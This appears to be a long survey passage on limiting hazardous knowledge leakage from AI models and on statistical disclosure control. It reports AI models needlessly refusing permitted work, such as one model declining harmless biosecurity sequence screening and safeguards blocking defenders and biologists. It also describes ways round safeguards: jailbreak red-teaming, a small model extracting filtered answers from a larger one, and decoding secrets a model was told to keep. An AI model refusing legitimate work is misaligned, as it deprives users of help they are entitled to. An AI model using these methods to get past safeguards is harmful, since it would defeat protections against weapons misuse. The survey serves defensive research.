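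In a test from the preprint by Glukhov and colleagues (2024), a small model sent questions to a larger one through filters and gained an average of 0.38 to 0.95 on biology and chemistry questions that the filters would have blocked if it had sent them directly. The test used only 99 multiple-choice questions and models from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. But in the published version, which used 744 questions, information again got past the filters, even when the larger model had been through unlearning.

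### A limit on the total

A developer could use this measure to set a limit, ε, on what anyone can learn from k questions:

expected leakage over k questions ≤ ε.

Glukhov and colleagues call this guarantee information censorship. "Expected" means averaged over the answers the model might give, since chatbots choose their words partly at random. The limit has to hold for the most revealing set of k questions and for every starting belief the developer considers possible. Only forbidden conclusions count toward the limit, so a user can become confident of something harmless without affecting it.

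The guarantee resembles a privacy-loss budget but is looser in that it limits only the average leakage, whereas differential privacy restricts the probability of every possible result. A model that leaks 0.5 one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time satisfies a limit of 0.05, even though the answers that leak could reach someone who would misuse them.

Finding the most revealing set of questions is impractical because there are too many combinations to check. The paper therefore proves a composition theorem, which starts from a limit of ε on each question:

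total leakage ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ.

D₂ measures how much the second answer depends on the first, apart from any connection through the forbidden answer. D₃ does the same for the third answer and the two before it, and so on.

An example with a secret digit shows why the extra terms matter. Suppose the secret is 5. One answer gives another digit, 7, chosen at random. A second answer gives the last digit of the sum of the secret and the random digit, which is 2. Neither answer alone makes any value of the secret more likely, so ε can be zero. Together they raise an attacker's belief in the right digit from 10% to 100%, a leakage of 2.30, and D₂ accounts for all of it.

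Glukhov and colleagues point out that the extra terms vanish if a single true value determines all the model's answers. The total is then at most k times the limit for one question. That assumption is hard to justify for technical subjects, where two answers may both depend on a third fact. It fails even in the salary database, because the two totals both include the pay of 39 other people. For free text, a developer would have to estimate the extra terms, and the theorem gives no way to do so.

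The theorem also assumes that the safeguard, unlike query auditing software, has no memory of past answers, because a user can always open a new conversation.

### Refusing at random

The preprint describes a mechanism that would satisfy the limit for a single question. It adapts a technique that statisticians use to protect people who answer sensitive survey questions. The software returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise sends an empty reply, where

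t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any one question),

up to a maximum of 1. If an answer could leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, t is 0.1, and users receive only one answer in ten. If the same limit has to cover ten independent questions, each question gets a limit of 0.005, and users receive one answer in a hundred.

Usefulness falls by the same factor. This calculation assumes that an empty reply is worthless to legitimate users, which is roughly true. The guarantee assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing to attackers, which holds if every question has the same chance of being refused. If the software refused more often when an answer was dangerous, a user could repeat each question and count the refusals to learn which answers were dangerous. A developer could restrict the mechanism to a whole subject, such as virology, which would reveal only that the subject is sensitive,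 but virologists would still lose 99 out of 100 answers.

Another problem is that someone can repeat a question until the model answers it. With t at 0.1, someone who asks the same thing 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer would have to count every attempt as a separate question, including attempts from other accounts, and lower t accordingly.

The mechanism can also fail when answers leak information only in combination. In the secret digit example, each answer leaks nothing by itself, so a developer who calculated t from single questions would set it to 1 and return both answers. The proposal is therefore better as an illustration of how much a guarantee might reduce a model's usefulness than as a product design.

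### How much legitimate users could learn

A cleverer safeguard might waste fewer answers, but the paper proves that any safeguard meeting the limit restricts legitimate users too. It assumes that these users, like attackers, value an answer for the information it gives them. What a user can learn from one answer is then at most

ε + N + P.

N is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain even if the user knew the forbidden answer. P is what an attacker would learn about permitted conclusions from the model's reply. The bound applies for every forbidden question, so the one with the smallest total sets the limit.

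Suppose a vaccine researcher is choosing among four equally likely explanations of a laboratory result. Becoming certain takes log 4, or about 1.39, nats of information. If the forbidden answer would also settle the researcher's question, N is 0. With P at 0 and ε at 0.05, the researcher can then learn at most 0.05 nats, less than 4% of what they need. If the two questions are unrelated, N is 1.39 and the bound doesn't limit what the researcher can learn.

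This bound quantifies the problem of dual-use knowledge. People whose questions overlap with an attacker's lose the most, and improving the filter cannot remove that overlap. Because the bound is an upper limit on the information users can get, a badly designed safeguard could leave them with much less. The bound is also less relevant to people who want something other than new information, such as help wording a grant application.

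### Forbidden answers and starting beliefs

To calculate leakage, a developer needs a list of forbidden answers. A multiple-choice question supplies one, but a list for a real hazard would have to include every working version of a procedure, even unpublished ones, so the list itself would be dangerous to keep.

The developer also needs to know what attackers believe at the start. An answer that completes a trained chemist's plan may mean nothing to a beginner. The experiment used the probabilities that a small language model assigned to each option to represent a person's beliefs. A developer who considers too few starting points may miss the attacker who lacks only one fact, but allowing for every possible attacker will mean having to treat almost any technical answer as a serious leak.

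These requirements are easier to meet for other kinds of content. A fact about one person, such as an age or salary, has a short list of possible values, and the developer may know the true one. For a particular passage of text, the forbidden answers are the exact wording and its near-copies, and a model that never trained on the passage can supply the starting belief.

The experiment's most serious weakness is that choosing the right option doesn't show that a person can use the knowledge. Someone can be 90% sure of an answer and still ruin every laboratory experiment. The questions came from WMDP, a set of proxy questions that researchers also use to test data filtering. The research group Epoch AI notes that WMDP's designers were trying to help models unlearn hazardous information rather than to measure practical laboratory knowledge. The attacker can also see from the options what to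 look for, while a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures what people can do. Researchers randomly give some participants access to language models and the others only the internet, then compare their results. They don't need a list of forbidden answers, and the comparison includes composition because participants can combine everything they learn during the trial. Anthropic argues that the internet is the right baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to a model. In some of its trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

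Trials became more urgent in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, recalls that it was unclear then whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work.

Models helped novices substantially on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 worked only one way. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question,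 so the comparison may favor the novices. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

Laboratory work gave a different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had to work out how to complete five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. One group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters.

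| Share who succeeded | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells in culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, which included growing cells. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a considerable benefit.

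The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on the main outcome. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, about three times as many as did. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with models did get further on average, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

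One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something or watching it done. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the notebooks and chat records for one task, which required participants to choose the right materials before doing any practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used a suitable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

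Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In an outside review, the group MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more of its tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

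A trial's result still has to be converted into a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it reflects the fact that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

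Trials are also slow. The laboratory study appeared six months after its last session, when newer models were already available. A developer can calculate leakage automatically for each new model, at least on proxy questions, and use the results to decide what to test with people. If a new model leaks much more than its predecessor, an old trial that found little uplift is no longer good evidence of safety.

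### Traces of a secret in ordinary answers

Leakage calculations usually start with questions related to the secret, but a model's answers to unrelated questions can also give it away. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) examines secrets in a model's context, the text available to it while it answers. An assistant's context might include a user's calendar, passwords or health records.

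The researchers put a random number in the context of eight commercial models and told each model to keep it secret. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then gave the models ordinary tasks unrelated to the secret and trained a small decoding model to look for patterns in the answers. In the best cases, the decoder recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing detectable when the number had four or more digits.

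The two-digit result is less impressive than it looks because the decoder had probably trained on nearly all 100 such numbers, but that does not explain the four-digit result.

Fairoze and colleagues trace the leak to suppression, in which a model systematically avoids the value it has to protect. Similarly, someone who wrote a long list of random digits without ever using a 7 would reveal that they were avoiding it. More elaborate instructions to keep the secret made the leak worse. The decoder got 5.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's secret digits right when the model had a one-line instruction, which is no better than guessing, and 64.3% when it had a long confidentiality policy.

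A filter that reads the answers would miss this, because the secret never appears in them. In a related test, the researchers inferred facts about users, such as health conditions, from routine answers. At the same false-alarm rate, their trained decoder detected 14.0% of the facts, compared with 8.2% for a language model that only read the text. The improvement is modest, and the decoder still missed most of the facts.

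The attack on numbers also worked only when the attacker knew how many digits the secret had and the instructions identified the value that the model should protect. Hazardous knowledge is spread through a model's weights and has no single value to avoid, so the experiment is not evidence that such knowledge leaks in this way. A developer can reduce the risk to personal facts by keeping them out of the context until a task needs them.

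## Refusals and less detailed answers in deployed AI models

Developers can take their time measuring leakage before a release, but a deployed product has to handle each question as it arrives. Anthropic runs separate screening models alongside Claude to block questions and answers that break written rules. OpenAI trains its models to give safe, more general answers to many requests they would once have refused. Both companies now use both methods to some extent.

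### Turning written rules into a screening model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its screening models, or classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution", which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every kind of content on the list. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known styles of jailbreak, and the researchers mix in a large amount of harmless text. Finally, they train a language model to distinguish permitted from restricted content. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and train again.

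The original system has two classifiers. One reads the question before Claude answers. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it, and after each token estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

### The price of blocking more attacks

About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours searching the first prototype for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a field. None of them got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic.

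A later version, trained on the rules for chemical weapons, was far more practical. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

On a risk-utility map, the prototype is safe but nearly useless, while the later version is slightly less safe and much more useful. Sharma and colleagues set maximum rates for refusing harmless requests and looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits, whereas a statistical agency would start from a maximum risk. The refusal rate also depends on the scope of the rules. When they also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

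*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four designs. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
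| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system needs little compute because its first stage is a small calculation on signals Claude already produces while writing. Only the 5.5% of traffic that this stage flags goes to a larger, stronger classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out the drawback that anything the first stage misses never reaches the stronger classifier.

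The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in safety. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the original design, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. All the refusal rates in the table include requests that the system was right to block, so the rates of mistaken refusal are lower.

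Blocking known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. In 2026 a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable general model, prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the known technique, and the next attack will probably use a different one.

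### Screening the question and screening the answer

A classifier that reads only the question can act before the model has written anything harmful, but it has to predict the answer. A question about a toxin might lead to first-aid advice or a recipe. A classifier that reads the answer can let the first-aid advice through, but it acts later, and nobody can take back text that has already reached the user. During Anthropic's prototype test, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

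A question classifier and an answer classifier work best together. On a sample of the testers' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a Claude model with ordinary safety training. Adding a question classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

Some answers also mean little without the question. "Yes, the second one" could refer to a paint colour or a poison, which is one reason the newer design checks the question and answer together. OpenAI's current system monitors the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to write something harmful. If it finds any, it pauses the output while a separate check runs.

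### Rewarding a safe, more general answer

Like a classifier, which outputs yes or no, OpenAI's earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach suits openly malicious requests but not dual-use ones. The wording of a dual-use request reveals little about who is asking, and a general answer may be harmless even if a detailed one is not.

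Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many requests, and other models score each answer for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

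An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative. Some invented scores show how the formula works:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detailed, mildly unsafe explanation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

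A seriously dangerous answer scores zero no matter how helpful it is, because its helpfulness is multiplied by zero. But the last row scores higher than the third, so the formula can reward a model for accepting a little risk in return for more usefulness. An agency with a fixed maximum risk would reject that answer if it exceeded the limit, even if it was very useful. Whether the formula rewards risk therefore depends largely on how much the scoring model marks down borderline answers.

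Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use requests. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

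That last gain is less valuable than it sounds because a model could gain a point by refusing more informatively. A flat refusal scores 1, and safety advice that doesn't help with the task scores 2. The result on 620 prompts related to biological risk is more relevant to researchers. On those prompts, the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point with no loss of safety.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time, the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time, and the two tied in the remaining cases.

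OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives biology results for more recent models, without the extra monitoring that surrounds them in use:

| Share of test prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

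Astra handled 3.0% of dual-use requests unsafely, down from 8.9% for Sol, but it refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. OpenAI reports that Astra improved overall on both safety and unnecessary refusals, so biologists fared worse than the average user. The prompts include synthetic and adversarial ones, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

### When less detail is enough

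A safe completion coarsens an answer, much as a census agency replaces exact ages with age bands. For example, it may give an accurate general account of how vaccines work but leave out the laboratory procedure. Unlike the agency, which can count the people in each age band, a developer can't count the possible procedures that would fit a general answer.

Leaving out detail removes most of the danger if the reader needs the detail and can't easily get it elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs accurate, specific help with nearly every step of a complex process and can't tell good advice from bad. They assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at any one step, based on their most successful tester. If a process has ten steps that all need such an answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is an illustration rather than an estimate,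 because it treats the steps as independent and ignores other sources of help.

A general answer only delays the user if the detail it leaves out is in a textbook. It delays a vaccine researcher as much as an attacker, and perhaps more if the researcher does this kind of work every day. A general answer can also reveal too much to an expert who has the laboratory skill and lacks only the idea, which is why OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing covers help with ideas as well as instructions.

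Coarsening fails if different tables use overlapping bands. Someone who is in the 20 to 29 band in one table and the 25 to 34 band in another must be between 25 and 29. Agencies can avoid this by using the same bands everywhere, but a model writes each general answer separately and may leave out different details each time. A developer can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which details every answer on a subject should omit, instead of scoring each answer on how general it is.

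Less detail can also limit the harm when a model makes a mistake. OpenAI's o3 had refusal training, while GPT-5 Thinking had safe-completion training. Graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to the biological prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

### Keeping a history of users

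Classifiers and safe completions deal mainly with one conversation at a time. OpenAI's system card warns that a user can combine permitted steps from several sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, concludes that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough. Both companies have therefore moved towards query auditing, which takes earlier answers into account.

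OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk. In this setting, the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests, and the monitoring software takes in more context. The setting depends on a judgement about the user rather than on the answers already given, so a virologist whose ordinary work looks suspicious could be refused more often from then on. OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they might help attackers. As with the Census Bureau's swapping rules, this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the balance between protection and usefulness.

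Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and its most powerful models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time staff look at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. An ideal auditor would keep its history forever, because an old answer can reveal as much as a new one. The 30-day limit reduces that protection for the sake of privacy.

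Even so, the developer has to store everyone's conversations to find the few that matter. This safeguard against one kind of disclosure creates a new collection of confidential text, which may include medical questions, legal advice and trade secrets. The Stack reports that the retention policy put off some enterprise customers. Banks and other regulated firms told Anthropic that they have strict rules about who may see confidential material.

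Anthropic's answer, announced in September 2026, is to let eligible business customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of weapons work, cyberattacks or stolen passwords, and send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff review them. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it relies on the customer itself being trustworthy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that the companies advising on the design were a self-selected group of large buyers. Private individuals, who also type confidential information into chatbots, had no comparable role.

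### What a refusal gives away

A classifier that checks only the question comes close to simulatable auditing, in which a refusal depends only on what the user already knows. Its decision reveals how the software interprets the user's words, but nothing about the answer. If a classifier that checks the model's draft answer blocks the reply to an innocent question, the user can infer that the draft contained something restricted or that the classifier made a mistake.

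Fable 5 passes most guarded questions to a less capable Claude model and tells the user, rather than refusing outright. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that at launch the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including a wide margin of probably harmless ones. A switch to the weaker model therefore revealed little more than that the question was about biology. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin. Far fewer people now lose access to the better model, but for those who do, the switch is stronger evidence that their question was close to guarded material.

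Anthropic could hide the switch to a weaker answer, but users would then mistake that answer for the best one available. Giving a broad reason, such as "This is a virology question", is honest and doesn't reveal which step the model left out.

### Who gets refused by mistake

The mistakes affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute first stage of their system flagged more harmless scientific requests when used alone than the larger classifiers did.

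When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions but caught most questions about biology and chemistry. An August update cut biology interventions by about 85%, which mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These refusals are deliberate, because legitimate and dangerous work can begin in the same way. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

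Some refusals are avoidable, however. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often Claude models declined requests to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 declined for 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 declined for 76.4% of toxins, a difference within the margin of error, but for only 6.6% of harmless sequences. On this task, Sonnet 5's extra refusals added little or no caution. Because the screening was protective, even the refusals on toxins hindered biosecurity work.

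Security researchers face a similar loss. OpenAI tested Astra with its ordinary safeguards and with those of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. On tasks that required showing a flaw is exploitable, which defenders often need to do before they can decide how urgently to fix it, Astra completed 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, it completed 7.4% and 76.9% respectively. An unapproved security officer at a small company therefore loses nearly all of the model's help with both kinds of work.

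## Checked releases and vetted access

Economists and medical researchers often need more detail than an agency can safely publish, much as virologists need more than a chatbot built to be cautious will provide. So besides publishing data, agencies keep the detailed records in a secure setting, let approved researchers work there, and check every result before it leaves.

### The Five Safes

Many agencies plan this kind of access with a framework called the Five Safes. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes its five parts. The table shows how they apply at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, where researchers can use confidential US records.

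| Part | What it requires | At a US research data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | An approved and appropriate use of the data | A written proposal that the agency accepts |
| Safe people | Trained and authorised researchers | A background check, fingerprints and an oath |
| Safe settings | A place that prevents unauthorised use and copying | A secure environment run with a research institution |
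| Safe data | No more identifying detail than the project needs | In some datasets, only the years or states requested |
| Safe outputs | Results that reveal nothing confidential | A review before results leave |

The agency judges the five together. Strict control of people and settings lets it offer records that it could never publish.

Getting access to restricted federal data takes time. The Census Bureau's *About Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* says researchers can apply through one website for data from 16 federal agencies and units. *One Front Door, Years in the Making* (Garnier, 2026) reports that a new version of the site opened in June 2026. On the application form, *SAP Project Proposal Questions in the SAP Portal*, applicants state where their team will use the data and, for some datasets, why they need particular years or states.

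Once the agency approves the project, each researcher who will use non-public records needs Special Sworn Status. They undergo a background investigation and swear to protect the data for life, with legal penalties if they break the oath. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* tells applicants to allow at least three to four months for this step. This is in addition to the wait for project approval, because they can't submit the paperwork until the project is approved.

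Access also costs money. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*, each agency sets its own charges, and a centre may add a fee for using its facilities. In a plan for widening access, America's DataHub (2023) wrote that the centres' users have traditionally been people at research-intensive universities, and that cost is a known barrier for others. Even a well-funded team can apply only if the agency is taking applications. In June, NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) warned that the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped accepting new applications and that the tax agency had postponed a research programme. These limits will matter more if the 2026 order against noise makes public tables less detailed.

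### Checking results before they leave

Output checkers start with rules of thumb. For a table, they usually require each figure to be based on a minimum number of people. For an equation fitted to data, they typically require at least ten more observations than coefficients. If a researcher fits ten coefficients to ten people's incomes, the equation can reproduce every income exactly, so publishing it could be as revealing as publishing the records.

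Many checkers treat these rules as a starting point and allow exceptions. For example, a zero in a table may show that nobody in a district earned more than a certain sum, which reveals something about every resident. But a zero for cancer of a particular organ among people born without it reveals nothing. Software can't easily tell these cases apart, so the researcher explains the exception and a trained person decides.

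Checking outputs takes skilled staff, and a shortage of them is holding back the expansion of secure research environments in Britain. Preen and colleagues built a tool that runs the routine tests as researchers work and marks each result as a pass, a fail or a case for review. It doesn't compare a new table with tables already released, so the checkers still have to catch differencing attacks themselves.

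### When the result is a trained model

Suppose a team in a secure environment trains a model to predict which intensive-care patients are likely to die. To use it, a hospital needs a copy of the model, which may be a file of a million numbers. A checker can read a table, but most models are too complex to check by eye, as *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) points out, so seeing nothing confidential in the file is no evidence that it is safe.

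Some models contain their training records. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a patient's outcome by looking up the most similar patients in its stored data, so anyone who receives the model also receives that data.

Jefferson and colleagues drew on interviews with 14 secure research environments in the UK and six elsewhere. None had a mature process for checking models, and the manual checks they relied on were probably inadequate. Better tools exist now, but practice still varies. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues report in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) that Findata, Finland's authority for the reuse of health data, asks anyone exporting a model to answer 28 questions, only one of which is about whether the model has withstood simulated attacks.

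### SACRO-ML

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, free software that helps checkers assess a model in two stages.

The first stage comes before training. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into groups with a series of questions and makes the same prediction for everyone in a group. In a widely used software library, the default minimum group size is one. A group of one patient carries the same risk as a table cell with one firm in it. SACRO-ML warns researchers if they choose a minimum below the one the environment's staff have set. It also detects when someone changes a setting after training without retraining the model, which would make a risky model look safe.

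After training, the software attacks the model. One set of attacks uses membership inference, which tests whether a person's record was in the training data. In another set, the simulated attacker has a patient's record with one value missing, such as whether the patient smokes, and runs the model with each possible value. If the model is clearly more confident with one value than with the others, the attacker guesses that value. Otherwise the attacker makes no guess.

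A correct guess may only show that the model has learned a general pattern, such as the link between smoking and lung disease. The software therefore runs the same attack on similar patients whose records the model never saw, and calculates

Attribute Risk Ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of unseen records guessed correctly.

If the attack is right about 30% of the training patients and 20% of the unseen ones, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as a leak, which is the baseline principle from the census dispute. For a numerical fact, the software counts a guess as correct if it is within 10% of the true value, a margin borrowed from the rules for withholding cells in tables.

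Some of the simulated attackers know more than a real one would, including which records the researcher used for training. Smith and colleagues chose these worst cases because staff can't control which attacks people use on a model after its release.

*A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) tested how well the early warnings could work. Preen and Smith trained tree models with many combinations of settings on six datasets, most of them medical, and ran a membership attack on each model. From one dataset of 1,776 patients, they derived simple rules for recognising the riskiest fifth of combinations. On the other five datasets, the rules classified 89 to 97% of combinations correctly. That accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because calling every combination safe would have been right 80% of the time, but the rules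 also caught at least 78% of the risky combinations in every test.

Avoiding those settings reduced accuracy only slightly. In one example, Preen and Smith scored both the model and the attack on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ruling out the risky settings lowered the best model's score by only 0.005 but the attack's by 0.13. On a risk-utility map, the release would be much safer and almost as useful.

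The rules can justify rejecting a model, but they can't show that one is safe. Preen and Smith also looked for warning signs in the finished models, such as very small groups. Models with all the signs were nearly always vulnerable, but many models with none were vulnerable too.

### How an average can hide one person

Checkers examine a table cell by cell, but the usual score for an attack on a model is an average over everyone in the data. Suppose an attack always recognises one patient with a rare disease and can only guess about the other 999. On the same scale, its score is

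(999 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.5005,

which looks like pure guessing even though one patient has no protection.

Brännvall and colleagues cite a real case in which an attack with a 0.1% false-alarm rate identified 4% of all training records, but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. They recommend reporting results separately for the most vulnerable people.

Removing those people from the data may only expose others. In another experiment, researchers deleted the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. The same attack then exposed records that had been safe before, probably because the people in them were now the unusual ones.

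### The European guidelines

Under EU law, data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the EU's main privacy law, only if the chance of being identified is insignificant for every person in it, not just on average. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how to test this and apply the same standard to AI models. The Board took comments until 30 October, so the text may still change.

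Under the draft, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria. No Record Isolation means that nobody's combination of characteristics is unique in the data. No Linkage means that an outsider can't match records to other information about the same person. No Inference means that nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that general knowledge wouldn't reveal. If the data fails any of these, the organisation has to analyse it further before deciding whether it is anonymous.

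The No Inference criterion matters most for models because a user can prompt a model with what they know about someone and see what else it reveals. The guidelines suggest testing whether an inference depends on a person's data by comparing a release made with that person's records to one made without them. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

An attack counts as successful even if it works against only one person, but the attacker must have good reason to trust the result. In one of the draft's examples, an attacker estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right but can't tell which, so the criterion is not violated. Muralidhar made a similar argument about the reconstructed census.

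Whether records are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. The same records may be anonymous for a researcher in a locked-down environment but personal data for the hospital that supplied them. However, the EDPB warns against relying on a contract that forbids re-identification. Such a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it, so it should only supplement technical protection.

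### What a failed attack proves

The guidelines ask organisations to document their tests but do not explain how to tell a good test from a weak one. In their November 2026 response, Brännvall and colleagues call for developers to validate re-identification tests the way laboratories validate measuring methods, since a failed attack may mean either that the model protects people well or that the attack was poor.

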